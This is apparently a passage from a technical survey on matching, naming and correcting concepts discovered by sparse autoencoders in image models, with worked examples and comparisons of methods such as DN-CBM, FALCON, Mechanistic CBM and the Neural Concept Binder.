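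A good match didn't reliably predict a good response. Across SAE types and sizes, the match and response scores rose together on synCUB, but on synCOCO their correlation was close to zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit affects groups it should leave alone. On synCOCO, 12% of these groups changed, and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but if the synCUB rate applies evenly to all 312 CUB attributes, a single edit would change about 65 unrelated ones. Some of these changes may come from the image editor rather than the SAE.

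The quality of the pairs also limits what the test can show. People checked every pair in synCOCO, but in synCUB they reviewed only those that a classifier had flagged. When they later checked a random sample without knowing which pairs had been flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs and 20.7% of the flagged ones, although the original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs. At least a tenth of the synCUB pairs may therefore contain a bad edit. The classifier also recognises attributes less well in the edited images, with its average F1 per attribute falling from 0.42 on real CUB images to 0.28, so an SAE may miss some changes simply because the image looks unusual.

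### Scores that untrained SAEs can pass

Any score meant to measure interpretability should be much lower for an SAE with random weights than for a trained one. Klotz and colleagues tested this on their own scores and on three popular alternatives.

| Score | What it measures | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAScore | response of matched units to an edit | near zero for untrained SAEs |
| FBMP matching | agreement with labels | clearly lower for untrained SAEs |
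| Monosemanticity | similarity of the images that activate a unit | little difference |
| FMS | how well a trained predictor can link units to labels | little difference on CUB, but a clear one on COCO |
| CKNNA | whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | higher for untrained SAEs |

CKNNA's result makes some sense, because a random transformation can preserve neighbours well, but it means the score can't be used as evidence of meaningful units. The monosemanticity result is less damaging, because Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all units, while its designers intended it for judging single units, where people agreed with it. The score can help find promising units within one SAE, but its average is a poor way to choose between SAEs.

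### Do SAE dictionaries contain labelled directions?

Rocchi and colleagues compare the directions as well as the activations. They train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on the same layer as the SAE to get a direction for each labelled concept. They then test whether each of these directions can be reconstructed as a weighted sum of the SAE's directions, with no negative weights. The set of all such sums for a dictionary is its concept cone.

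For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither number is negative. It contains the labelled direction (1, 1), but not (1, −1), for which the closest vector in the cone is (1, 0). Coverage is the squared length of these closest vectors divided by the squared length of the labelled directions, so it is 1 for (1, 1) and 1/2 for (1, −1). (In practice, a penalty also keeps the number of SAE directions small.)

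Rocchi and colleagues compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones. R² is the share of variance in the CBM's scores that a linear function of the SAE's codes can explain. F1 here measures whether the 20 strongest units for an image correspond to its 20 strongest CBM concepts. Each cell gives the trained value first, then the untrained one.

| Image model and data | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
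| ResNet50, CUB | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 |

The trained dictionaries cover surprisingly little of the labelled directions, much less than the untrained ones do. Random directions point all over the space, so they span a wide cone, whereas training concentrates the directions where the activations are. High coverage is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has learned concepts.

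R² is more informative on ImageNet, where training more than doubles it. An SAE's code as a whole evidently carries much of what the CBM measures, but the low F1 suggests that this information isn't held in single units that match the CBM's concepts. On CUB, even the untrained SAEs in the table get 0.85 and 0.77, perhaps because, with thousands of units and at most 11,788 photographs, a linear function can fit the scores closely without any real correspondence.

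Even when discovered units together cover a concept fully, no single unit has to match it closely. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can be added in equal amounts to give exactly (1, 0), yet each is about 37 degrees away from it.

Coverage also depends heavily on how many units may be active. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, allowing 10% of the units to be active instead of 0.12% raised coverage from 0.05 to 0.96, but raised R² only from 0.74 to 0.76. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs covered 58% to 75% of the CUB directions, compared with 14% to 25% for TopK. Rocchi and colleagues consider this higher coverage an advantage of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, along with a closer average alignment between directions and activations, but both types had a lower F1 than TopK.

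The CBM uses 168 human-labelled attributes for CUB, but its 3,545 ImageNet concepts come from an automatic pipeline based on a vision-language model. Agreement between discovered concepts and the ImageNet concepts is therefore largely agreement with another model's labels.

### How few labels can suffice

Matching thousands of units to hundreds of concepts takes many labelled images. If each number in an encoding already represents one concept, we only need to learn which number goes with which concept and how to convert its values. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) shows how many labels this takes.

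Let the encoding of an image be M₁, …, M_d and its labelled concepts C₁, …, C_d. Fokkema and colleagues assume that

$$C_i = T_i\big(M_{\pi(i)}\big) + \text{noise} ,$$

where the permutation π gives the number that belongs to concept i, and T_i converts its values. If M₃ represents an object's height in arbitrary units, for example, T might convert it to centimetres.

They fit one regression per concept. First they expand each M_j into p features, such as M_j itself (p = 1) or several curves that allow a bent relationship. If Φ holds these features for n labelled images, the regression finds the coefficients β that minimise

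$$\frac1n\lVert C_i-\Phi\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt p\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lVert\beta^j\rVert ,$$

where β^j holds the coefficients for M_j. The penalty, known as the group lasso, pushes all coefficients of an irrelevant M_j to zero together. The length of β^j then measures how strongly concept i depends on M_j. The last step chooses the permutation with the largest total length, which is the same assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves.

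Suppose the lengths for two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first concept, and 0.5 and 0.4 for the second. Matching each concept separately would assign the first number to both. The best permutation assigns the first number to the first concept and the second number to the second, because 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 0.1 + 0.5. Using the best permutation corrects mistakes in individual regressions, provided the numbers and concepts really do correspond one to one.

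The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The encoder separates the true factors perfectly, apart from their order and a reversible change to the values of each.
- Each labelled concept depends on one of these factors. (An extended version allows a group of numbers per concept.)
- The noise in the labels follows a normal distribution.
- The numbers in the encoding are almost uncorrelated. With one feature each, no correlation may reach 1/14, or about 0.07.

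To find the correct permutation with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{64c^2\sigma^2\left(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}$$

labelled images. Here σ is the size of the noise, E is half the length of the smallest true coefficient group, and c is a constant that grows as the allowed correlation approaches 1/14.

For ten concepts with p = 1, σ = 0.1, coefficients of length 1, a 5% risk of error and correlations up to 1/28, the bound is about 2,500 images. For 1,000 concepts it is about 4,500, because the bound depends on the number of concepts only through its logarithm. Correlation matters more, since ten concepts would need only about 130 images if the numbers were exactly uncorrelated. Each image needs a label for every concept, so the total number of labels still grows with the number of concepts.

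A second version of the estimator uses kernels, which let T_i take almost any shape. This version finds the correct permutation in the limit of infinite data, but it has no bound for a given number of images.

In practice, far fewer labels can be enough. Fokkema and colleagues tested the estimator on computer-generated images of objects whose position, rotation, colour and lighting vary. They used two encoders, CITRIS-VAE and iVAE. With the simplest, linear version, they got these results:

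| Labelled images | CITRIS-VAE, wrong matches | CITRIS-VAE, R² | iVAE, wrong matches | iVAE, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | −0.35 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.16 | 24% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.38 | 0% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.43 | 0% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.44 | 0% | 0.48 |

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction of the concept's value, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With 100 images, nearly all matches were right, but the predicted values were poor, and more labels hardly improved them. Finding the number that corresponds to "rotation" is evidently much easier than predicting the rotation from it. The straight-line fit is partly responsible, since neural networks reached R² values of 0.65 and 0.74 with 10,000 images, though they needed about 100 times as much computation.

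The figure of 100 images may also leave out some labels, because Fokkema and colleagues grouped the encoding's 32 numbers, several per factor, by training networks to predict the true factors. The quality of the encoder matters too. On synthetic data that iVAE separated badly, 20% of matches were wrong with 100 labelled examples and 2% with 1,000.

The method suits encodings with one block per attribute, if the blocks are as well separated as it assumes. It doesn't fit an ordinary SAE, which has many more units than there are labelled concepts and may split one concept across several of them.

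### Reading attributes from the Binder's symbols

The Neural Concept Binder also works well with few labels, because each symbol already stands for a group of similar objects. *Neural Concept Binder* repeats the decision-tree test of its symbols with smaller training sets. A decision tree predicts an attribute through a series of simple questions about the encoding. With 50 or 20 labelled encodings, the symbols overtake SysBinder's continuous encodings.

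| Labelled encodings | CLEVR, continuous | CLEVR, symbols | CLEVR-Easy, continuous | CLEVR-Easy, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 93.3% | 94.7% | 91.1% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 79.1% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 94.2% |

When a decision tree has 2,048 continuous numbers to split on and only 20 examples, it can easily find a threshold that separates the colours by accident. It has fewer chances to do so with at most 16 symbols per object. A classifier better suited to continuous encodings might narrow the gap.

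The advantage also depends on good clusters. With K-means instead of HDBSCAN, accuracy on CLEVR with 20 labels fell to 73.5%, below that of the continuous encodings. With HDBSCAN's default settings it was 90.5%, slightly higher than with the settings chosen by search. Results also varied considerably across three training runs, with a standard deviation for 20 labels on CLEVR of about 5 percentage points for the symbols and 9 for the continuous encodings.

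Random sampling wastes some of a small labelling budget. CLEVR has eight colours, and if they are equally common, 20 randomly chosen objects will miss at least one colour 47% of the time. The tree can't predict a colour that is missing from its training labels. Labelling one or two objects for each symbol in a colour block would prevent most of these omissions.

### Matching by similarity without paired labels

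We can sometimes match concepts without any image that has both a code and a label, by comparing the similarities among the discovered concepts with those among the human concepts. Similarities among discovered concepts could come from the angles between their directions, and similarities among human concepts from people's judgements or text vectors.

Suppose that people rate the similarity of red and orange at 0.8, orange and blue at 0.2, and red and blue at 0.1. Three units, u, v and w, have these similarities:

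| Pair of units | Similarity |
|---|---|
| u and w | 0.8 |
| u and v | 0.2 |
| v and w | 0.1 |

The most similar pair, u and w, must be red and orange in some order, so v is blue. Since u is closer to v than w is, u is orange and w is red. In general, if S holds the similarities between human concepts and T those between units, we look for the permutation π that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(S_{ij}-T_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2 .$$

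The Hungarian algorithm can't solve this problem directly, because how well one concept matches depends on how we match the others. Finding an exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. Small errors can also change the answer. In the example, we can tell red from orange only by the difference between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some concepts have no unique match even with perfect similarities. If eight hues are equally spaced around a circle, we can rotate the circle by any number of steps or reflect it without changing any similarity, so 16 matchings fit equally well. Labelling one hue leaves two matchings, and labelling a second that isn't directly opposite the first leaves one.

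## Naming and correcting discovered concepts

Without concept labels, naming a discovered unit requires a model that connects images with words. CLIP produces image and text vectors that can be compared directly, and a language model that accepts images can propose a name from examples. These names are often plausible but sometimes wrong, so someone still has to check and correct the concepts.

### The nearest word in CLIP

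CLIP puts images and text in one space, so we can compare the direction of an SAE unit with the vector of a word. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name*, name units this way. Their method, DN-CBM, trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and runs the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder, T. A unit with direction p gets the word v with the highest cosine similarity:

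$$\text{name}(p) = \arg\max_{v}\, \cos\big(p, T(v)\big) .$$

The SAE has no offsets, so p points in the same direction as the reconstruction of an image that contains only this concept. Since CLIP learned to match images with captions, the word closest to p is a reasonable guess at the concept.

Suppose that a unit for Christmas trees has the direction (0.8, 0.6).

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the unit |
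|---|---|---|
| tree | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| ornaments | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Christmas tree | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 |

Rao and colleagues found two units, one for Christmas trees and one for trees in a field, that were both named "tree" because the vocabulary contained only single words. Adding "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the vocabulary gave them different names, while removing "tree" changed their names to "ornaments" and "branches". Two bridge units were named "prague" and "lisbon" when "bridge" was missing. Units with the same name may therefore represent different concepts, so it's worth comparing their images before merging them.

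The formula always returns a word, even when none fits. In examples from De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM's explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike includes "kramer" and "flea", and its explanation for a melanoma consists mainly of "magnesium" and "ted".

The cosine gives some warning of this. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge units with high, intermediate and low cosines. The higher the cosine, the more often a unit's images had something recognisable in common, and people generally found the names of such units accurate. But a low cosine can also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word for a unit whose images do have something recognisable in common.

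Discovering units first may not help someone who already has a list of attributes. With the attribute names of a labelled dataset as the vocabulary, DN-CBM's units reached a Jaccard index (the overlap of two sets divided by their union) of 18.3%, while retrieving images by attribute name with CLIP alone reached 22.0%.

The method doesn't work for DINOv2, which has no text encoder. The cosine similarity between a DINOv2 direction and a CLIP word vector is meaningless, even if both have the same number of dimensions.

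### Captions from activating and contrasting images

For a model without a text encoder, CLIP can describe a unit from the images that activate it rather than from its direction. FALCON, the method in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), does this for single neurons in a model's last layer, but the same steps would work for SAE units.

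1. Collect the images on which the neuron exceeds a threshold, and crop each one to the region that a heat map marks as most responsible.
2. Use CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images.
3. Extract the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the captions. A word's score for one image is the highest similarity among the captions that contain it, or 0 if none does. Average these scores over the images.
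4. Find contrasting images, on which the neuron is below its average although the other neurons have similar values. Discard every word that also describes these images.

For example, suppose that the best captions containing "dog" have similarities of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 for three images, while those containing "corded" have 0.30, 0.27 and 0. The scores are 0.30 for "dog" and 0.19 for "corded", so the more general word ranks higher. FALCON uses the contrasting images to correct this. For a neuron that responds to komondors, which are white dogs with corded coats, the contrasting images also produced the words "dog" and "white", so FALCON dropped these and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

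This step can remove useful words. The contrasting images show that being a dog isn't enough to activate the neuron, but the neuron still may not respond to a shaggy rug. A program that used it as a general detector of shaggy things could fail, so the discarded words are worth keeping as context.

In a user study, participants considered 84% of FALCON's top six words relevant, and 95% of its highest-ranked words. They preferred its descriptions to those of MILAN and Net-Dissect, which rely on human annotations, 86% of the time. The question favoured FALCON because participants had to choose the description that fitted the activating images but not the contrasting ones. Participants also judged the names on the images that had produced them, so the study doesn't test predictions for new images.

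Only about 20% of neurons exceeded the threshold on more than ten images, and some of those had no visible theme. Pairs of neurons had clearer themes. In one model, one neuron responded to rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater plants. Images that strongly activated both showed the texture of morels, as expected if concepts are directions that span several neurons.

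Kalibhat and colleagues also transferred names between models. They trained a linear map from the activations of one model to those of another whose neurons already had names, then gave each name to the neurons with the largest weights in the map. In the examples they show, the images fit the names, but they don't report an error rate.

### Names and labels from a multimodal model

De Santis and colleagues go further with Mechanistic CBM, a pipeline that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to produce labels as well as names.

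To name a unit, GPT-4.1 receives the ten images that activate it most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Five of the inactive images are random, and the other five are the most similar to the active ones. GPT-4.1 is not allowed to use a class name, since a concept called "great grey shrike" would explain nothing in a bird classifier. If it does, the pipeline prompts it again.

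The pipeline then merges names that have the same meaning. It puts each name into a sentence that states the domain, such as bird species, converts the sentence to a vector with a text model, and merges names whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.98. Because the comparison uses only the wording, two units with different functions merge if GPT-4.1 describes both vaguely.

An open-source model, InternVL3.5, shows how much this depends on the namer. It gave more generic names, and many more of them merged:

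| Dataset | Concepts with GPT-4.1 | Concepts with InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 278 | 195 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 73 | 38 |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 1,768 |

The test also used a different text model but kept the same cutoff of 0.98, so generic names may not explain all the extra merging.

For each concept, GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images as having or lacking it. Up to 500 come from the unit's strongest activations. The pipeline adds an equal number of inactive images, half random and half similar to the active ones, and spreads both groups across the classes so that the concept isn't tied to one class. The pipeline sends the images to GPT-4.1 in grids of 25, so 1,000 images take 40 calls. Each call also includes the concept's name and a reference grid of the unit's top 25 images. Labelling one concept takes about two minutes and costs $0.14.

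De Santis and colleagues train a new layer to predict the labels from the image model's activations. They do this instead of attaching the name to the SAE unit, which would be simpler, because the name is only a hypothesis and is hard to verify. The new layer's loss covers only the image-concept pairs that have a label.

Suppose a unit named "yellow head" also responds to yellow flowers. A program that reads the unit directly will report yellow heads in pictures of flowers. If GPT-4.1 labels some of these pictures as lacking a yellow head, the new layer can learn to ignore the flowers. The layer can also repair absorption, as when a "dog" unit is zero for Dalmatians. Images that resemble those that activate the unit, but don't activate it themselves, will probably include some Dalmatians, and GPT-4.1 can label them as dogs.

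The new scores match the name more closely than the unit did, but they may no longer describe what the unit does in the original model. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that the layer could predict the labels from something that occurs with the concept rather than from the concept itself, and that they have no systematic way to check this.

### How accurate the automatic labels are

De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 293 CUB attributes, with 25 images for each.

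| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with CUB's labels |
|---|---|
| grid of 25 images and the name | 65.9% |
| grid of 25 images, the name and reference images | 69.5% |
| one image at a time, the name and reference images | 74.0% |

Some of the disagreements are CUB's mistakes, because a single non-expert labelled each attribute and distinctions such as red and rufous are partly subjective. Still, these labels need checking before they can be trusted. Showing one image at a time helps, but it takes 25 times as many calls, which would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

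The type of error matters as much as the overall rate. In a related test, GPT-4.1 reported an attribute in about 20% of ordinary images that lacked it. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 images have an attribute and GPT-4.1 finds them all, it also wrongly marks 180 others, so only 36% of its positive labels are correct. If 500 images have the attribute and it finds them all, 83% of its positive labels are correct. This is a good reason to choose half of the images from those that activate the unit.

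De Santis and colleagues used the same test to check whether a mixed unit corrupts the labels, replacing 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the original attribute in 23.2% of new images with the intruding attribute, compared with 19.8% of other images that lacked the original one. They conclude that the contamination had no meaningful effect. But each grid had only one new image with the intruding attribute, so the test can't rule out an increase of about eight percentage points. The intruding attributes were also random, whereas an SAE unit is more likely to mix things that look alike or occur together.

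Highlighting can introduce errors too. Some names for skin lesions referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighted skin around a mole.

Where no human labels exist, De Santis and colleagues measure how well the new layer predicts GPT-4.1's labels on test images. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the layer gives a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it, was 90% for CUB, 81% for skin lesions and 89% for ImageNet. These results show that the layer can learn the labels, but not that the labels are right. If GPT-4.1 labels every reddish belly "rufous", the layer will learn the same mistake and still score well.

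Anyone who depends on a particular concept should label a random sample by hand. If 20 of 100 automatic labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%, which is usually precise enough to decide whether the concept is usable.

### Editing the Binder's symbols by hand

The Neural Concept Binder stores its concepts as a list of encodings and symbols, so a person can correct them without training anything. The main edits are merging two symbols, deleting an entry or a whole symbol, and adding a new one.

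Suppose each encoding in block C is a single number. At first, C1 mixes red and grey, and C2 and C3 both stand for purple. The table shows four successive edits.

| Encoding | Stored object | At first | Merge C3 into C2 | Delete the grey entry | Add C5 for grey | Delete C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | C1 | C1 | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| 2 | grey | C1 | C1 | – | C5 | C5 |
| 5 | purple | C2 | C2 | C2 | C2 | C2 |
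| 6 | purple | C3 | C2 | C2 | C2 | C2 |
| 9 | blue | C4 | C4 | C4 | C4 | – |

New objects get the symbol of the nearest entry, so their symbols change as follows.

| New object | At first | Merge C3 into C2 | Delete the grey entry | Add C5 for grey | Delete C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| purple, at 5.8 | C3 | C2 | C2 | C2 | C2 |
| grey, at 2.2 | C1 | C1 | C1 | C5 | C5 |
| grey, at 3.4 | C1 | C1 | C2 | C5 | C5 |
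| blue, at 8.7 | C4 | C4 | C4 | C4 | C2 |

Merging symbols works as expected. Deleting an entry is riskier because the objects it covered may be assigned to neighbouring symbols. After the grey entry is deleted, one grey object is still classified as red and the other becomes purple. Deleting C4 causes blue objects to be classified as purple too. Deletion works best for a stray entry surrounded by correct ones, such as a purple object stored under "red" by mistake.

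*Neural Concept Binder* makes an exception when a user deletes all but one of the symbols in a block. If every object got the remaining symbol, the block could not distinguish between objects. The method instead gives the deleted entries one shared symbol, so a program can still distinguish the kept concept from everything else.

Adding symbols can recover information that clustering missed, such as whether an object is on the left or the right. In one experiment, a simulated person either merged the symbols of a position block into "left" and "right", or replaced them with encodings of chosen examples. Both edits let a classifier easily identify the side, although the experiment covers only one trained model. Replacing the symbols takes less inspection because nobody has to look through the old ones.

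If the problem is in the encodings, the encoder needs more training, for instance with colour labels for some objects. The extra training changes the encodings, so someone has to rebuild the list and inspect it again. The experiments in *Neural Concept Binder* cover only edits to the list.

SAE units allow similar corrections. Grouping units, as FBMP does, is equivalent to merging symbols, and ignoring a unit is equivalent to deleting a symbol. Ignoring a unit is safer, since its images are not reassigned to another unit. If a concept is missing, a linear probe can supply the new direction it needs.

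### People and language models as correctors

*Neural Concept Binder* also tests using GPT-4 to correct the discovered concepts. GPT-4 lists the properties of each stored example, such as "red" and "cube". If the examples of a symbol have no property in common, the procedure deletes the symbol. If all the examples of two symbols share a property, the procedure merges the two symbols.

The rules for deleting and merging symbols are both fragile. If GPT-4 describes the relevant property correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 25 examples of a symbol right only 60% of the time, so the procedure could delete 40% of the good symbols. The merging rule would combine "cube" and "sphere" if the stored examples of both happened to be red. In practice, GPT-4 did remove or merge too many symbols. This helped a Sudoku solver when it had one or three examples per digit but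 hurt it when it had five or ten.

The "human" corrector in the comparison with GPT-4 was a decision tree trained to predict objects' true attributes from their symbols, and the procedure deleted the symbols that the tree hardly used. These deletions improved Sudoku solving throughout. But the tree had access to correct labels, which GPT-4 did not, and it never merged symbols. The experiment therefore shows that well-informed deletions help, but not that a person looking at examples would do better than GPT-4.

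GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are also old models by October 2026. Newer ones probably describe images more accurately, but better descriptions wouldn't fix the merging rule. It makes sense to have a language model propose edits and a person look at the examples before accepting them, especially for merges, which are hard to notice afterwards.

*Neural Concept Binder* warns that a malicious user could easily tamper with an editable list. In the colour example, adding an entry at 5.5 with the symbol C1 would cause every purple object between 5.25 and 5.75 to be labelled red. The stored examples would reveal the added entry, but only if someone looked at C1 again. Recording every edit helps, as does running a fixed set of images through the list before and after each change to see which symbols differ.

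### Using text and labels during discovery

Methods can also use text earlier, so that names and directions match from the start. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) starts with an SAE on CLIP. A multimodal model describes the images that most activate each unit, and a language model summarises the descriptions into candidate names. The language model also scores the names, and the method drops those that refer to something not visible in an image or to a shortcut, such as the background.

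The SAE's directions then play no further part. Gong and colleagues rebuild each image's vector as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

$$a \approx \sum_j w_j\, T(c_j) ,$$

where c_j is a name and w_j its amount in the image. In the earlier example, the text vector for "Christmas tree", (0.71, 0.71), would replace the unit's own direction, (0.8, 0.6). An amount then belongs to a name by construction, and its meaning is as reliable as CLIP's text encoder.

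An algorithm chooses the names by repeatedly adding the one that most reduces the reconstruction error. It rejects any name whose text vector is a weighted sum of vectors already chosen. This prevents repetition, but it also limits the number of concepts to the number of dimensions, whereas an SAE can have many more. If "tree" and "ornaments" come first in the two-dimensional example, the algorithm has to reject "Christmas tree", even if it would be useful. Dropping background concepts also prevents users from finding out whether the original model relies on backgrounds. Like DN-CBM, the method needs a model that links images to text.

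Partial labels don't have this restriction. One way to use them is to reserve some SAE units for labelled concepts and add a term to the loss:

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda S(z)+\mu\sum_{k\in K}\ell(z_k,y_k) .$$

Here K is the set of concepts labeled for the image, and ℓ measures how far unit k is from its label y_k. The labels don't constrain the remaining units, which can still learn other concepts.

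Such a term can counteract absorption. In the earlier Dalmatian example, separate units for "dog" and "spotted coat" need amounts of 1 and 1, but a single unit that points along (1, 1) needs only 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59λ per Dalmatian. The label term outweighs this reduction if leaving the "dog" unit at zero adds more than 0.59λ to the loss. If only one Dalmatian in ten has a label, the amount added for that image must exceed 5.9λ.

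Labels used this way carry the same risk as the examples for a CAV. If every labelled dog is on grass, the reserved unit may learn to detect grass instead of dogs. Even if a unit matches its label, the SAE might not have found the concept unaided. A researcher can test this by training a second SAE without the labels.

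## Classifiers and solvers built on discovered concepts, compared with supervised ones

How good a classifier built on discovered concepts looks depends on what we compare it with. Three baselines are useful:

- A classifier whose concepts people labelled shows whether discovery can replace annotation.
- A classifier whose concepts a language model proposed also needs no human labels. It shows whether taking concepts from the image model works better than guessing them in advance.
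- The black box, which is the same image model without any concepts, shows how much accuracy the concepts cost.

Most published comparisons use language-model concepts and the black-box model as baselines. Only a few include human-labelled concepts, mainly on the bird photographs in CUB. All of these comparisons can mislead if the concept scores carry hidden information about the class.

### Leakage

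Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings, but the "black wings" score is typically 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for ravens. A classifier can then separate the two species with a threshold of 0.8, although the concept is equally true of both. The explanation "this is a crow because it has black wings" is therefore misleading. Correcting the scores also stops working, because raising a raven's score from 0.7 to 1 to reflect its plainly black wings makes the classifier label it a crow.

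Some leakage is defensible. If a score of 0.7 meant that the wings were partly grey, it would record a real difference that a yes-or-no label leaves out, and removing it would needlessly reduce accuracy. Somebody who only wants correct predictions might even accept the crow and raven scores. But anyone who uses the concept to explain or correct a decision needs to know which kind of information the score carries, and the score alone isn't enough to tell. One way to check is to take images that all have the concept and see whether the score varies with how visible the property is or with the image's class.

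### Why random words can work as concepts

Leakage can be so strong that the concepts' meanings don't matter at all. Suppose that an activation a has n numbers, that a concept layer G turns it into K scores, s = Ga, and that the black box computes its class scores as Wa. If K is at least n and the rows of G point in enough different directions, there is a matrix V with VG = W, so that

$$Vs = VGa = Wa .$$

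A classifier that receives only the concept scores can then copy the black box exactly. For example, suppose two neurons have activations a₁ and a₂, and two concepts with random names have the scores a₁ + a₂ ("pizza") and a₁ − a₂ ("ladder"). If the black box uses a₁ to detect crows, the classifier can recover a₁ by adding the two scores and halving the result.

De Santis and colleagues cite findings that about half as many concepts as there are numbers in the activations can be enough to preserve the black box's accuracy, when every class may use every concept. Their Mechanistic CBM exceeds that ratio on CUB, with 278 concepts for 512 numbers, and on ImageNet, with 2,648 concepts for 2,048 numbers. High accuracy alone would therefore be little evidence that these concepts mean anything. For skin lesions, the model has only 73 concepts for 2,048 numbers.

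A test on CUB replaced the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza", and the usual annotation model labeled images for them. One method tested was VLG-CBM, in which a language model proposes concepts for each class and an object detector marks them in images. With random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the black-box model's accuracy using only one or two concepts per decision, because the original VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes it belongs to. If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of crows, the phrase becomes a label for the crow class.

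When the detector looked for every concept in all images, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names. Mechanistic CBM did better with real concepts than with random words when each decision used about three to five concepts. With ten or more, the difference largely disappeared. Even with few concepts, random words did much better than chance, perhaps because a model prompted to find "bird pizza" still has to rely on something visible, such as colour or roundness.

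### Counting the concepts behind a decision

A fair comparison therefore has to fix the number of concepts per decision. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. If NEC is 5, the score for "crow" is a weighted sum of about five concepts.

NEC also limits the total vocabulary. With the seven classes of skin lesion, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts, even if one class looks very different from image to image. De Santis and colleagues therefore introduce the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is based on individual decisions. For one image and one class, let u_k be the size of concept k's contribution, meaning its score times its weight, without the sign. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest and find

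$$\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k\Big\} .$$

NCC is the average of this number over all images and classes. τ is usually 0.95. If six concepts contribute 4, 3, 2.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the three largest sum to 9.5, so the count is 3. NEC would count all six. With τ at 1, the two measures agree unless a concept score is exactly zero.

On the skin lesions, Mechanistic CBM used 47 different concepts at an NCC of 5 and reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 70.1%. At an NEC of 5, it used 29 different concepts and reached 69.0%. Short explanations make errors easier to trace. In one image, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

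However, both measures count concepts for one class at a time, while the model compares all the classes to make a decision. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, count every concept that is active in an image and has a non-zero weight for any class. By this count, VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5 used an average of 3,019 concepts per ImageNet image. Because counts for the same model can differ this much, a report should state which one it uses.

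### Mechanistic CBM and DN-CBM at matched sparsity

De Santis and colleagues give the most careful comparison because they compare all methods at the same NCC. Each table cell gives the accuracy at an NCC of 5, then the average accuracy over NCC values from 5 to 30. The figures for skin lesions are balanced accuracies.

| Method | Source of the concepts | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
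| Black box | none | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | discovered, then labelled by GPT-4.1 | 73.7 / 74.2% | 70.1 / 71.5% | 72.2 / 73.6% |
| DN-CBM | discovered in CLIP | 48.1 / 66.2% | 42.5 / 53.6% | 60.2 / 70.0% |
| Label-free CBM | language model | 58.1 / 71.1% | 64.3 / 67.3% | 62.2 / 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM, all images annotated | language model | 69.1 / 72.3% | 64.6 / 70.8% | not run |

(VLG-CBM would have taken about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.)

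Mechanistic CBM ranks first in every comparison, and its lead is largest when explanations are short. On CUB, it beats VLG-CBM by 4.6 percentage points at an NCC of 5 and by 1.9 points on average.

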